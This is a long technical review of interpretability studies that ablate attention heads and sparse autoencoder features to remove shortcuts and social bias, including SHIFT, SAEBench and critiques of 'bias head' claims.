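target scores = original scores + β × (negated scores − original scores)

They chose the smallest β, starting from 1, at which some other answer beat the original by a margin, which was larger where the model had been more confident. They then trained Gemma 3 12B to match these targets on one of their six sources of questions. The share of changed answers rose from 58% to 97% on that source and from 47% to 85% on the other five, while average performance on four general tests fell by only 0.4 points.

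### Heads that respond to content

The shortcut is fairly easy to identify in negated prompts, but harder to identify in everyday reasoning, where the particular things a sentence mentions may or may not matter. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave people and language models 433 questions with two possible answers, such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", followed by "warmer" or "colder". The right answer is "colder", because the soup is not on the stove. People answered 71% of all the questions correctly, and their answers depended on details that should make no difference. For example, 79% chose "colder" when the question mentioned coffee instead of soup, but fewer than 1% did when it mentioned stew.

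To find the heads behind such effects, Studdiford and Lupyan made two kinds of change to each question. A *content* change, such as replacing a painting with a vase, keeps the right answer the same. An *abstraction* change, such as replacing "North of" with "South of", alters the right answer. They estimated how much each head's response to each change shifted the right answer's lead over the wrong one. They called a head *content-sensitive* if it responded more to content changes and *abstraction-sensitive* if it responded more to abstraction changes. The scores are averages of signed shifts, so the method could miss a head whose large content effects go in opposite directions and average out to near zero.

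They then set growing numbers of heads to zero, up to half of all the heads in the model, and compared the two groups with random heads drawn from the rest. They measured agreement with people as the correlation between the model's lead for the right answer and the share of people who chose it. Their measure of accuracy was the average lead itself, not the percentage of right answers. They also used a second set of 96 questions that differ only in the object they mention. Each figure below is the result of removing content-sensitive heads minus the result of removing the other group:

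| Measure | Models and questions | Compared with random heads | Compared with abstraction-sensitive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people | Gemma-4-12B, main set | −0.21 | −0.20 |
| Agreement with people | 15 models, main set | −0.12 | −0.14 |
| Agreement with people | Gemma-4-12B, object set | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Lead of the right answer | Gemma-4-12B, main set | +0.65 | −0.42 |
| Lead of the right answer | 15 models, main set | −0.26 | −0.27 |
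| Lead of the right answer | Gemma-4-12B, object set | +3.40 | −3.19 |

Removing content-sensitive heads also reduced the models' agreement with people more than removing either of the other groups did. But people got 29% of the questions wrong, so agreeing with them includes sharing their mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got 90% and 87% right but resembled people less than some weaker models did.

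The accuracy results do not show that content sensitivity is harmful. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads left accuracy lower than removing random heads did. In Gemma-4-12B, it left accuracy higher than removing random heads did, but removing abstraction-sensitive heads left it higher still. If content-sensitive heads carried a harmful shortcut and abstraction-sensitive heads carried the correct reasoning, accuracy should have been higher after removing the content-sensitive heads than after removing the abstraction-sensitive ones. These figures also compare ablations with each other, not with the intact model, so they cannot show that a group of heads is harmful.

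The definition of content sensitivity helps to explain this. A head is content-sensitive if it responds to a change of object in questions where the object doesn't affect the answer. The same head may supply knowledge that other questions require, such as which things break when they fall. It would then contribute to the correct mechanism on some questions and interfere with it on others, and removing it would remove the knowledge along with the errors.

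## Gender cues in occupation classifiers, removed feature by feature

Ablating a whole attention head can remove useful knowledge along with a shortcut, so researchers have looked for smaller units to ablate. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which respond to one recognisable thing, and a researcher can switch off each feature separately. In the best-known test of this approach, researchers removed gender cues from a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses. The approach worked well, but deleting words such as "she" from the training texts also worked well.

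### Splitting activations into features

Heads and single neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Someone who masks a head to reduce a social bias, for example, also removes whatever else that head does. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used sparse autoencoders to get around this problem. An autoencoder of this kind takes an activation vector x from the language model and rewrites it as

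x = f(1)·v(1) + f(2)·v(2) + … + f(n)·v(n) + b + ε

Each v(i) is a fixed direction, and these directions are the features. The number f(i) is how active feature i is on this particular token, and it is never negative. The vector b is a constant, and ε is the error, the part of x that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Training minimises

(size of ε)² + λ × (f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))

The second term pushes most of the activities to zero, so a few features out of many have to account for each vector. For Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders with 64 times as many features as x has numbers.

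To ablate feature i, they set f(i) to zero and left everything else unchanged, including the error. This subtracts f(i)·v(i) from the activations. Suppose the vector at "she" consists mainly of 4 × "female pronoun" and 2 × "subject of the sentence". Zeroing a head that copies this vector forward removes both components, while ablating the pronoun feature leaves the grammatical information intact.

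Explaining a model's behavior also seems to take fewer features than neurons. On a grammar task that requires choosing the verb form that agrees with a subject, about 100 units from the autoencoders explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to explain half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 and 50,000. Marks and colleagues point out that these comparisons overstate the autoencoders' advantage, because some of their units are error terms, each of which is a whole vector of unexplained content.

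### Male professors and female nurses

*Bias in Bios* is a dataset of professional biographies labeled with each person's occupation and gender. Marks and colleagues used only the biographies of male professors and female nurses as training data, so gender predicts every label in this *ambiguous set*. Unlike the planted actor names, the gender cues were already in the texts, and the researchers created only the correlation, by choosing which biographies to include. They tested on a *balanced set*, which has equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

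The classifier is a small output layer trained to label the biographies, on top of a language model whose weights were left unchanged. In Pythia, this layer reads the average activation over all token positions.

They report three figures on the balanced set. *Profession accuracy* is the share of people whose profession is classified correctly. *Gender accuracy* is the share of outputs that match the label the person's gender would predict. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. A classifier that relies only on gender would score 50%, 100% and 0%, in that order, and one that relies only on profession would score 100%, 50% and 100%.

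Because the four groups are equally large, the profession and gender accuracies together reveal how the classifier does on each kind of group:

average for male professors and female nurses = profession accuracy + gender accuracy − 50%

average for female professors and male nurses = profession accuracy − gender accuracy + 50%

The Pythia classifier had a profession accuracy of 61.9% and a gender accuracy of 87.4%. It therefore got 99.3% of the familiar combinations of profession and gender right but only 24.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

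### How SHIFT chooses what to remove

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's performance on the ambiguous set, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person look at each of these features and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
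4. Optionally, retrain the output layer on the same ambiguous set, with those features still off.

The first step uses an estimate because there are too many features to ablate one at a time. If the classifier's loss changes by s for each unit of change in a feature's value f(i), setting f(i) to zero should change the loss by about −s × f(i). A single backward pass gives this slope for every feature. The estimate fails when the slope changes as f(i) falls to zero. If a biography contains so many female pronouns that the classifier is already certain, slightly weakening the pronoun feature has no effect, but removing it may have a large one. Marks and colleagues therefore averaged the slope over ten points between zero and the feature's actual value. This helped most in the earliest layers, where the simple estimate was too low.

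Ranking features by their average effect works well for a cue that occurs in nearly every text, as gender does in biographies, but less well for rare cues. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, recommend also measuring a feature's effect on only the texts where it is active. Suppose a feature responds to an actor's name that occurs in 0.3% of reviews, as in ActorCorr, and ablating it changes the classifier's label for half of those reviews. Its effect is 50% on those reviews but 0.15% on average, so it could easily rank too low to be selected.

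In the second step, Marks and colleagues judged each feature by the texts on which it was most active and the output words it promoted. They rejected 55 of the 67 features for Pythia and 43 of the 46 for Gemma. Many of the rejected features promoted words associated with women in biographies of women.

This judgement replaces a shifted test set. A gender feature helps in-distribution and harms accuracy after the shift, but the ambiguous set shows only the help. A person can still reject the feature by recognising that gender isn't part of the task. SHIFT therefore needs no labelled examples of male nurses or female professors, and in principle the person doesn't have to know the shortcut in advance. The experiment did not test whether SHIFT works without that knowledge, because Marks and colleagues created the confound and then judged the features themselves. They also acknowledge that different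 people may interpret the same feature differently.

### Accuracy before and after

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Two of them used labels from the balanced set to pick the neurons or features most responsible for gender accuracy, and ablated as many of these as SHIFT had. The *concept bottleneck* ablates nothing, but trains an output layer that sees only how closely a text's activations match each of a list of concepts. The *oracle* is an output layer trained on the balanced set, so gender never misled it. Each cell gives profession, gender and worst-group accuracy, in that order:

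| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 87.4 / 24.4 | 67.7 / 81.9 / 18.2 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 / 87.5 / 24.4 | 67.3 / 82.3 / 18.0 |
| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 / 73.2 / 41.5 | 65.1 / 84.3 / 5.6 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 / 54.3 / 62.9 | 80.8 / 53.7 / 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 54.0 / 76.0 | 76.0 / 51.5 / 50.0 |
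| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 / 52.0 / 89.0 | 95.0 / 52.4 / 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 60.1 / 67.7 | 90.2 / 50.1 / 86.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 / 49.4 / 91.9 | 95.0 / 50.6 / 93.1 |

In Pythia, SHIFT without retraining raised accuracy on the unfamiliar combinations from 24.5% to 84.5% and lowered it on the familiar ones from 99.3% to 92.5%, as one would expect from removing a shortcut.

The result for Gemma looks worse, since one group is still at 50.0%. That group must be one of the two unfamiliar combinations, because the familiar ones average 77.5%, and if one of them were at 50.0%, the other would be above 100%. The unfamiliar combinations average 74.5%, so the other one is at 99.0%. Gender hardly affects the output any more, so a gap this wide between female professors and male nurses suggests that the ablation made the classifier favour one occupation. An output layer can easily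 correct a constant preference, which would explain why retraining helped Gemma so much.

Retraining is also a demanding test of the ablation, because gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set and a new output layer would use any trace of it that was easy to read. Gender accuracy still stayed at about 52% in both models, so little of the shortcut can have remained in a usable form. In the Laya decision model, by contrast, the route from the option names stayed in place after training had suppressed its effect.

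Ablating neurons worked much worse than ablating features, even though the researchers used balanced labels to choose the neurons. Ablating 43 neurons in Gemma made the classifier slightly more dependent on gender. Marks and colleagues say this is because the neurons most involved in gender also help with profession. Another likely reason is that they ablated equal numbers of neurons and features. If it takes 50,000 neurons to do what 500 features do on a grammar task, 43 neurons may be far too few to remove the classifier's dependence on gender. The researchers also planned to run SHIFT itself on neurons, but gave up because people could interpret almost none of them.

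The random features are a weak control because most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given text, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. Random features chosen from those active on the biographies would have been a better comparison.

### Is the test too easy?

Other researchers repeated the Pythia experiment and argued that it says little about whether SHIFT is useful. Of the 55 features that Marks and colleagues removed, 10 came from the embedding layer, which gives each token its starting vector before any head or MLP layer has processed it. A feature there can respond only to the token itself, such as "she" or "Mrs". The critics removed these 10 features and the 45 later ones separately. They also tried deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training an ordinary output layer on what was left of the ambiguous set:

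| Pythia-70M | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 24.4% |
| 45 later features ablated | 84% | 58.5% |
| 10 embedding features ablated | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| All 55 ablated | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| All 55 ablated, output layer retrained | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words deleted, no ablation | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Removing the 10 embedding features improved accuracy more than removing the other 45 together, mainly for the worst group. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) had already reported much the same result. Profession accuracy there was 86% when only the embedding features were removed and 84% when only the later ones were. Deleting the gendered words from the text worked as well as the full method with retraining, and didn't require an autoencoder.

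The figures for deletion come from a classifier that uses layer 1 of the network. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues used, deletion reached only 86.5%. But in a different language model, the critics got 92.7% from the embeddings alone. A classifier can therefore nearly match the oracle by averaging over the words of a biography, without any of the context that a language model adds. This means that an autoencoder whose features only identified the current token could have passed the test.

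The critics consider Bias in Bios, or any dataset as simple, a poor test of SHIFT, but they do not conclude that the method is bad. Although they accept that later work on more complex datasets has been promising, they consider those settings artificial too. They would be convinced if SHIFT did more than simpler methods could to improve a classifier that depends on something more abstract than particular words, such as a deception detector.

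That seems a fair reading. Deleting words requires knowing which words to delete, and SHIFT could help someone who doesn't. Once that person has seen a few features for female pronouns, though, deleting the pronouns is easier. SHIFT would have a clearer advantage with a cue that no word list can capture, such as the overlap between two sentences, but the biographies contain no such cue.

### A score for removing shortcuts

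Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into an automatic test of autoencoders. The idea is that a good autoencoder should put a concept such as gender into a few features of its own, so removing those few should remove the shortcut. In one version, a language model takes the place of the person who judges the features. Its ratings agreed only moderately with human ones. A simpler version has no judge. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), a recent study that still uses the test, describes the procedure: train a separate classifier to predict the shortcut itself, find the k features that contribute most to it, and zero them in the biased classifier without retraining that classifier. The score is

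(accuracy after ablation − accuracy before) ÷ (oracle's accuracy − accuracy before)

A score of 1 means that the ablation recovered all the accuracy lost to the shortcut, and 0 means that it recovered none. The formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma when applied to the profession accuracies of Marks and colleagues. A low score does not always mean that the features failed to capture gender information. Retraining later brought the Gemma classifier up to the oracle's level, so most of its missing 0.70 had another cause.

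The test also requires a classifier that has learned both cues, which training does not always produce. When Karvonen and colleagues trained output layers on Gemma-2-2B with large batches, gender accuracy on balanced data was below 55%, even though gender matched every training label. With smaller batches, the classifier learned a mixture of both cues. The classifier for professors and nurses still relied more on profession (86% accuracy) than on gender (64%), whereas the Gemma classifier of Marks and colleagues had relied mainly on gender. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treated profession as the shortcut in Gemma and tried to improve gender accuracy. As with counting and nesting brackets, the researchers chose which cue to call the shortcut.

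Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the score as one of eight measures in a larger benchmark, *SAEBench*. They applied it to more than 200 autoencoders of seven types, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, and focused on the effect of removing 20 features. In Gemma-2-2B, *Matryoshka* autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features together in nested groups, scored best, and the original ReLU design scored worst.

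Most types of autoencoder scored lower as their number of features grew, while Matryoshka autoencoders generally improved. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that *feature splitting* caused the decline. A small autoencoder might have one feature for women, while a large one has separate features for, for example, women in hospitals and women in universities, so removing 20 features leaves more of the concept behind. Twenty is also a smaller share of a large autoencoder's features, but the decline still appeared when they removed more. Matryoshka autoencoders did not show their advantage in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents occupations and demographic groups less clearly.

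### When a perfect autoencoder scores badly

Chanin (2026), who co-wrote SAEBench, advises researchers in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* to stop using the removal score. Such scores are hard to judge mainly because nobody knows a language model's true features. Chanin therefore built artificial activations from 16,384 known features, trained 35 autoencoders on them, and checked whether the autoencoders that recovered those features best also scored higher.

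With 10 features removed, better autoencoders tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.65. But a perfect autoencoder, which Chanin constructed directly from the true features, scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features removed, the correlation was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score lower. In variants of the artificial model, the correlation with 10 features removed ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

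The problem may come from removing a fixed number of features. If a perfect autoencoder has a single feature for gender, removing 500 features also removes 499 others, some of which the classifier needs. An autoencoder that spreads gender over hundreds of features loses less of what the classifier needs. The score would then penalise autoencoders for separating concepts, which it should reward. SHIFT avoids this problem because a person decides how many features to remove.

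Tests on a real language model, Gemma-2-2B, raised similar doubts. With 500 features removed, scores fell as the autoencoders trained for longer. With 10 removed, two of four autoencoders showed the same decline. But when Chanin shuffled the directions of a working autoencoder's features or replaced its weights with random ones, the score dropped from 0.21 to about zero. The score is therefore useful for distinguishing a working autoencoder from a broken one, but it is a poor way to choose between two that work.

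This weakens SAEBench's ranking of autoencoders more than its broader conclusions, since Matryoshka autoencoders also did best on several other measures. It matters little for the original SHIFT experiment, whose evidence is one classifier's accuracy on the four groups rather than a comparison of autoencoders.

### Features that depend on one dataset

SHIFT needs a person to recognise a shortcut. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, looks for shortcuts by checking which features a classifier stops using when part of its training data is left out. The classifiers detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. They are trained on 18 datasets, many of which contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier can do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, if every email in the training data comes from one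 harmless dataset, looking like an email predicts that a prompt is safe.

Fomin measured the problem by training on all the datasets but one and testing on the one left out. A classifier using the activations of Llama-3.1-8B ranked a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one 99.6% of the time in an ordinary test, but 91.2% on left-out datasets. For three other language models, the drop was 8 to 16.5 percentage points.

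To find the features responsible, Fomin trained a classifier on sparse autoencoder features. It gives each feature j a weight w(j) and adds up the weighted activities. Training it again without dataset i gives a new weight, w(j, without i). The feature's *retention* is

r(j) = the smallest value, over all datasets i, of w(j, without i) ÷ w(j)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 4.0. Leaving out a single dataset usually changes this only to 3.8 or 3.9, but leaving out one particular dataset reduces it to 0.4. The feature's retention is then 0.4/4.0, or 0.1, so nearly all of its weight came from that dataset. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this rule, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 in Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share of shortcuts rises from 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 to 28% at 0.5 and 56% at 0.7.

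Fomin divides the 14 features into two kinds. Eight were about as common in harmless prompts as in malicious ones and seem to identify a dataset, for example by its formatting. The other six were clearly more common in malicious prompts, so they would have looked like good evidence of an attack, but their weight still depended on a particular dataset. This division is even less stable than the total. Moving the line between "about as common" and "clearly more common" can change the size of the first group from 8 to anywhere between 3 and 13.

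The method separates stable features from unstable ones without anyone naming a shortcut first, and requires only a record of which dataset each prompt came from. Fomin changed the training data and compared the resulting weights but didn't switch off anything in the language model, so this is not an ablation. Low retention therefore doesn't show that a feature is harmful.

When Fomin removed the 14 features, the classifier's average score on unseen datasets with both kinds of prompt fell only from 0.867 to 0.866. The score on one dataset rose by 2.8 points, and the score on another fell by 2.4. Removing the 22 features in Gemma raised accuracy by 0.7 points. Fomin concludes that other features make up for the missing ones, and does not claim that the flagged features cause the drop on unseen datasets.

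Some of the flagged features may not be shortcuts. Six of them depended on Mosscap, a collection of attempts to extract a secret password, and the only other source of such attacks was a set of 114 prompts. A feature that detects requests for a password would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it detects a real attack. The test could also miss a shortcut. If malicious prompts were longer than harmless ones in every dataset, a feature for length would keep its weight whichever dataset was removed, and would count as stable.

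Fomin also removed the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best identified which dataset a prompt came from. Average accuracy on unseen datasets fell by 1.75 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Accuracy changed much more on some datasets, rising by 21 points on a collection of malicious emails and falling by 34 points on a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. The directions that identify the dataset evidently also carry some of the information that identifies an attack.

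## Heads said to carry social bias, and what an ablation score can show

Each biography in the gender experiments came with the person's real occupation, so researchers could tell when a gender cue had misled the classifier. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look for the attention heads behind social bias in chat models, where there is often no right answer to check against. If someone asks a model whether men or women are more trustworthy, researchers can only score its answer for unfairness. They use that score to choose which heads to switch off, then use it again to judge the result. The reported improvements are large, but it is hard to say what the chosen heads do.

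### Masking heads to get fairer answers

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, collected 2,516 questions that offer a choice between two social groups. They asked each question twice, once with an instruction to answer directly and once with an instruction to think step by step. A second language model judged an answer fair if it declined to choose or gave a fair explanation, and unfair if it picked a group. Across eight models, an average of 52% of direct answers were unfair, compared with 9% of step-by-step answers.

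Han and colleagues suspected that a few heads produce the unfair answers and stay mostly inactive when the model reasons first. They scored each head by how strongly it pushes towards the answer that the model gave:

score of head h = average over the answer's tokens of (output of h · r)², counting only positive products

Here r is an average direction taken from the answer's own tokens. The heads were ranked once on unfair answers and once on fair ones, and those near the top only for unfair answers were set to zero. The table shows the percentage of direct answers that were unfair. In the two-message version, the user names the two groups in a second message.

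| Model and format | No masking | Random heads | Selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, one message | 57.9 | 68.1 | 28.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, one message | 31.7 | 27.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two messages | 47.5 | 65.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two messages | 83.1 | 85.3 | 53.6 |

The paper describes the models' loss of general ability as minimal, but Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test fell from 58.8% to 52.1%. A preliminary test on heads in Qwen's last layer recorded only the size of the change in unfairness, not its direction, yet the text describes the changes as increases of up to 60 points. If that is right, masking the supposed bias heads made the answers less fair.

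Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *BiasGym*, planted a stereotype before looking for its heads, much as Eshuijs and colleagues had planted actors' names. They added one new token to a model's vocabulary and trained only that token, on 500 short texts about people from an unnamed country who are, for example, always late. They then asked the model about people from this country and measured how much each head directly favoured the stereotyped answer over a neutral one. Finally, they zeroed the heads that favoured it most and had the model write about real countries. A judge model rated the stereotyping in each text from 0 to 3. The selected heads below are ones that the search missed without the planted token:

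| Ablated | Llama 8B | Llama 3B | Gemma 9B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.49 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 1.15 | 1.12 |
| 12 random heads | 1.22 | 1.19 | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| 12 selected heads | 1.14 | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.85 | 0.82 |

The selected heads did better than the random ones in every model, but the random ones achieved between 30% and 77% of the reduction. The full method, which also includes an instruction to avoid stereotypes, lowered the ratings to between 0.38 and 0.73, but the instruction alone lowered them to between 0.62 and 0.87.

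Patching provides stronger evidence for these heads. When Islam and colleagues copied the activations of 30 heads from runs with the planted token into an ordinary Llama 3B, its rating rose from 1.34 to 1.82, most of the way to the 2.00 scored by the model with the token. These heads probably carry the planted stereotype. It is less certain that they also carry the stereotypes the model learned in pre-training.

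Zeroing whole heads can harm a model's general performance, as Jahan (2026) found in four small models in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*. Jahan measured bias as the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences. In DistilBERT, zeroing 20 of the 72 heads cut the gap from 10.8 points to 2.2 but raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, from 13.6 to 25.2. Removing only the four directions in each head's output that changed most with the pronoun cut the gap to 2.5 points and raised perplexity only to 14.5.

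The gap is an imperfect measure, because damage that halves both probabilities also halves the gap between them. Jahan used the same sentences to choose the heads, find the directions and measure the gap, and acknowledges that the method may have become specialised to those sentences.

### What the bias score could be measuring

Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, rebuilt the method of Han and colleagues on the same two models, using 60 questions to find the heads and 80 others to test them. Direct answers were again unfair far more often than step-by-step ones, at 80% versus 23% in Qwen and 78% versus 17% in Llama. Alam then asked whether the selected heads have anything to do with bias.

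The bias scores might instead reflect answer length, since "Men" is a short answer and a polite refusal is a long one. Alam scored all the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, regardless of fairness. The new scores had a strong negative correlation with the bias scores, −0.95 in Qwen and −0.77 in Llama. Four further checks gave consistent results, so the "bias heads" seemed to be simply responding to short answers.

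Alam tested this by breaking the link between fairness and length. Two new prompts told the model either to answer in one short sentence or to state its choice and explain it in detail, which produced short refusals and long unfair answers. The table shows how the scores of the ten heads selected earlier correlated with length and with the "unfair" label under each instruction:

| Instruction | Correlation with length | Correlation with "unfair" |
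|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | −0.68 | +0.78 |
| Think step by step | +0.22 | +0.62 |
| Choose and explain in detail | −0.28 | +0.39 |
| Answer in one short sentence | −0.03 | +0.73 |

The sign in the middle column changes from row to row, while the correlation with unfairness is always positive. If the heads tracked length, the middle column would be about the same in every row. The strong overall correlation with length came mostly from differences between the prompts. The choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the heads' scores, compared with 43% for length and 27% for the fairness label. Alam had predicted that the length explanation would survive this test, but reports that it failed.

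Ruling out length does not show that the heads carry bias. In 59 of the 60 one-sentence answers, the label "unfair" coincided with naming a group. All 47 unfair answers named a group, because Alam's labelling rule counts an answer as unfair only if it names the group it chooses. Of the 13 fair answers, 12 named no group and said something like "not determined by gender". A head that responds to the word "men" would therefore get the same score as a head that makes the model prefer men. More data of the same kind could not distinguish the two, a problem statisticians call *non-identifiability*.

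Alam sometimes states this result too broadly. The paper's abstract says that length, too, can't be separated from the label within any single prompt, but Alam rejected the length explanation using one-sentence answers that did separate them. The near-perfect match between label and group names also comes only from those very short answers, and a longer refusal could name both groups.

A more basic problem with calling these heads bias heads is that the measure Han and colleagues use counts almost any choice between the groups as unfair. A model that chose between them at random would score close to 100%. The measure shows whether a model makes a choice, but little about which group it prefers.

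### Ablating the heads again

Han and colleagues do not specify which layer the direction r comes from, so Alam selected ten heads under each of two readings and switched them off:

| Model and reading of r | Unfair before | Unfair after | Unclassifiable answers, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76.2% | 77.5% | 0 |
| Qwen, head's own layer | 76.2% | 87.3% | 1 |
| Llama, head's own layer | 70.8% | 79.5% | 7 |
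| Llama, final layer | 70.8% | 58.2% | 25 |

Unfairness fell only in the last row, where 25 of the 80 answers fitted neither label. Alam attributes the fall to damaged output and excludes it. The percentages leave out unclassifiable answers, so the 58.2% in that row is 32 unfair answers out of 55. Dividing by all 80 would give 40%, which would make the damage look like an even greater improvement in fairness.

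Finding no effect means more if the same procedure can find one elsewhere. Alam therefore reversed the selection and ablated ten heads that ranked near the top only on fair answers. This turned 8 of Qwen's fair answers and 13 of Llama's unfair, and turned no unfair answers fair. Two results from Qwen weaken this check. The rise in unfair answers was within the range that random heads produced, and ablating one of the two sets of supposed bias heads produced exactly the same counts. Both kinds of head may simply help the model refuse.

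Alam's replication shows that a lower unfairness score is not enough to establish a head's role. It does not settle whether the original method works, because Alam used far fewer questions and compressed versions of the models, and had to guess how many heads to select, which Han and colleagues do not state.

Better evidence would come from experiments in which bias and other explanations predict different results. Alam suggests comparing the probabilities of fixed answers, so that length and wording cannot vary, or keeping the prompt the same for fair and unfair answers. For example, if the fixed answers are "men", "women" and "neither", ablating a head that carries a preference for men should change the relative probabilities of "men" and "women", while ablating a head that supports refusal should mainly change the probability of "neither". Matched sentences such as Jahan's also control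 length, but they differ only in the pronoun, so a head that merely detects pronouns could still look biased.

### When either of two heads is enough

The opposite mistake is to conclude that a head is irrelevant because ablating it changes nothing. Suppose that heads A and B both detect the name Clara Voss in a film review, and that a later MLP layer adds 4 points to "positive" if at least one of them reports the name. Everything else in the review subtracts 2 points:

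| Switched off | MLP layer | Everything else | Lead of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| A | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| B | +4 | −2 | +2 |
| A and B | 0 | −2 | −2 |

Removing either head alone has no effect, even on the logit difference, but removing both eliminates the shortcut.

Redundancy is easier to detect when the heads' contributions add up, as they may have in BERT's word-matching heads. The logit difference then shows how much each head contributes, even if no single ablation changes the label.

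Testing every pair of heads soon takes a lot of compute. A model with 144 heads has 10,296 pairs, and one with 1,024 heads has more than half a million. Even testing every pair is not enough if three heads can replace one another.

### Backups that appear after an ablation

Heads A and B both contribute to the output of the intact model. Self-repair is harder to detect because a backup component may contribute very little until another component is removed. The best-known example occurs when GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, known as name movers, copy "Mary" to the final position. Ablating all three lowers Mary's lead over John by only 0.28 points from 2.57, because eight backup heads make up for most of the loss.

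Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, look for such backups by measuring each candidate's effect twice. Let S be a set of components that the researcher already knows to be important. The score of a candidate u is

growth of u = size of u's effect with S switched off − size of u's effect with S switched on

In the Voss example, suppose S contains only head A. With A on, ablating B changes nothing, and with A off, it changes the lead by 4 points, so B's effect grows by 4. A head that does nothing in either case gets 0, and so does a head that matters equally in both. (Gong and colleagues measure the size of an effect by how much it changes the model's whole set of output probabilities, so they don't need to know the right answer.)

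They prove that measurements on the intact model can be insufficient. A perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone, so no score based only on these can tell them apart.

When one of the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small and one other head were picked at random, their score ranked the backup head higher 94% of the time. The best standard score on the intact model did so 67% of the time. Measuring each head's effect only after removing the name movers, without subtracting its effect before the removal, gave at most 77%. A measure designed for this task reached 97%, but it requires knowing which two names to compare.

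To check that the result was not due to damage in general, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that best matched the name movers in depth and in the damage they caused. With the 16 best matches in place of the name movers, the score fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. They also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their normal output, and Mary's lead fell sharply. The backups therefore respond to the ablation in a way that sustains the answer.

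The method could help with an incomplete ablation, such as that of the actor-name heads, which left a serious loss of accuracy for one actor. A researcher could treat the ablated heads as S and look for other heads whose effect grows. But the researcher has to find S first, and in the Voss example A and B both look useless at the start, so nothing would suggest testing B with A removed.

### Repair or a standing counterweight?

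Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that an ablation activates. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always oppose a signal. On this account, removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair even though nothing has switched on.

They had four models judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They paired each true statement with a false version and set the core to various values, or *doses*. A dose of +1 is the core's normal value, −1 is its value on the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. For another component r, they propose that

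contribution of r = own + γ × dose

where "own" is what r contributes at dose 0 and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. A component with a negative γ is a *counterweight*.

Suppose "own" is +1 and γ is −3. In the normal model, at dose +1, the component contributes −2, which works against the right answer. When the core's signal is removed, at dose 0, it contributes +1. To a researcher who compared only these two states, the component would seem to compensate for the ablation, although its rule never changed. If "own" were +3 instead, the component would contribute 0 normally and +3 after the ablation, as a dormant backup would.

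Telling a steady response from a switch requires intermediate doses. Ahmad and colleagues fitted straight lines to three doses and tested them on two others. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at those two doses, depending on the model. Of 81 components that the core can affect, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the Mary and John task followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

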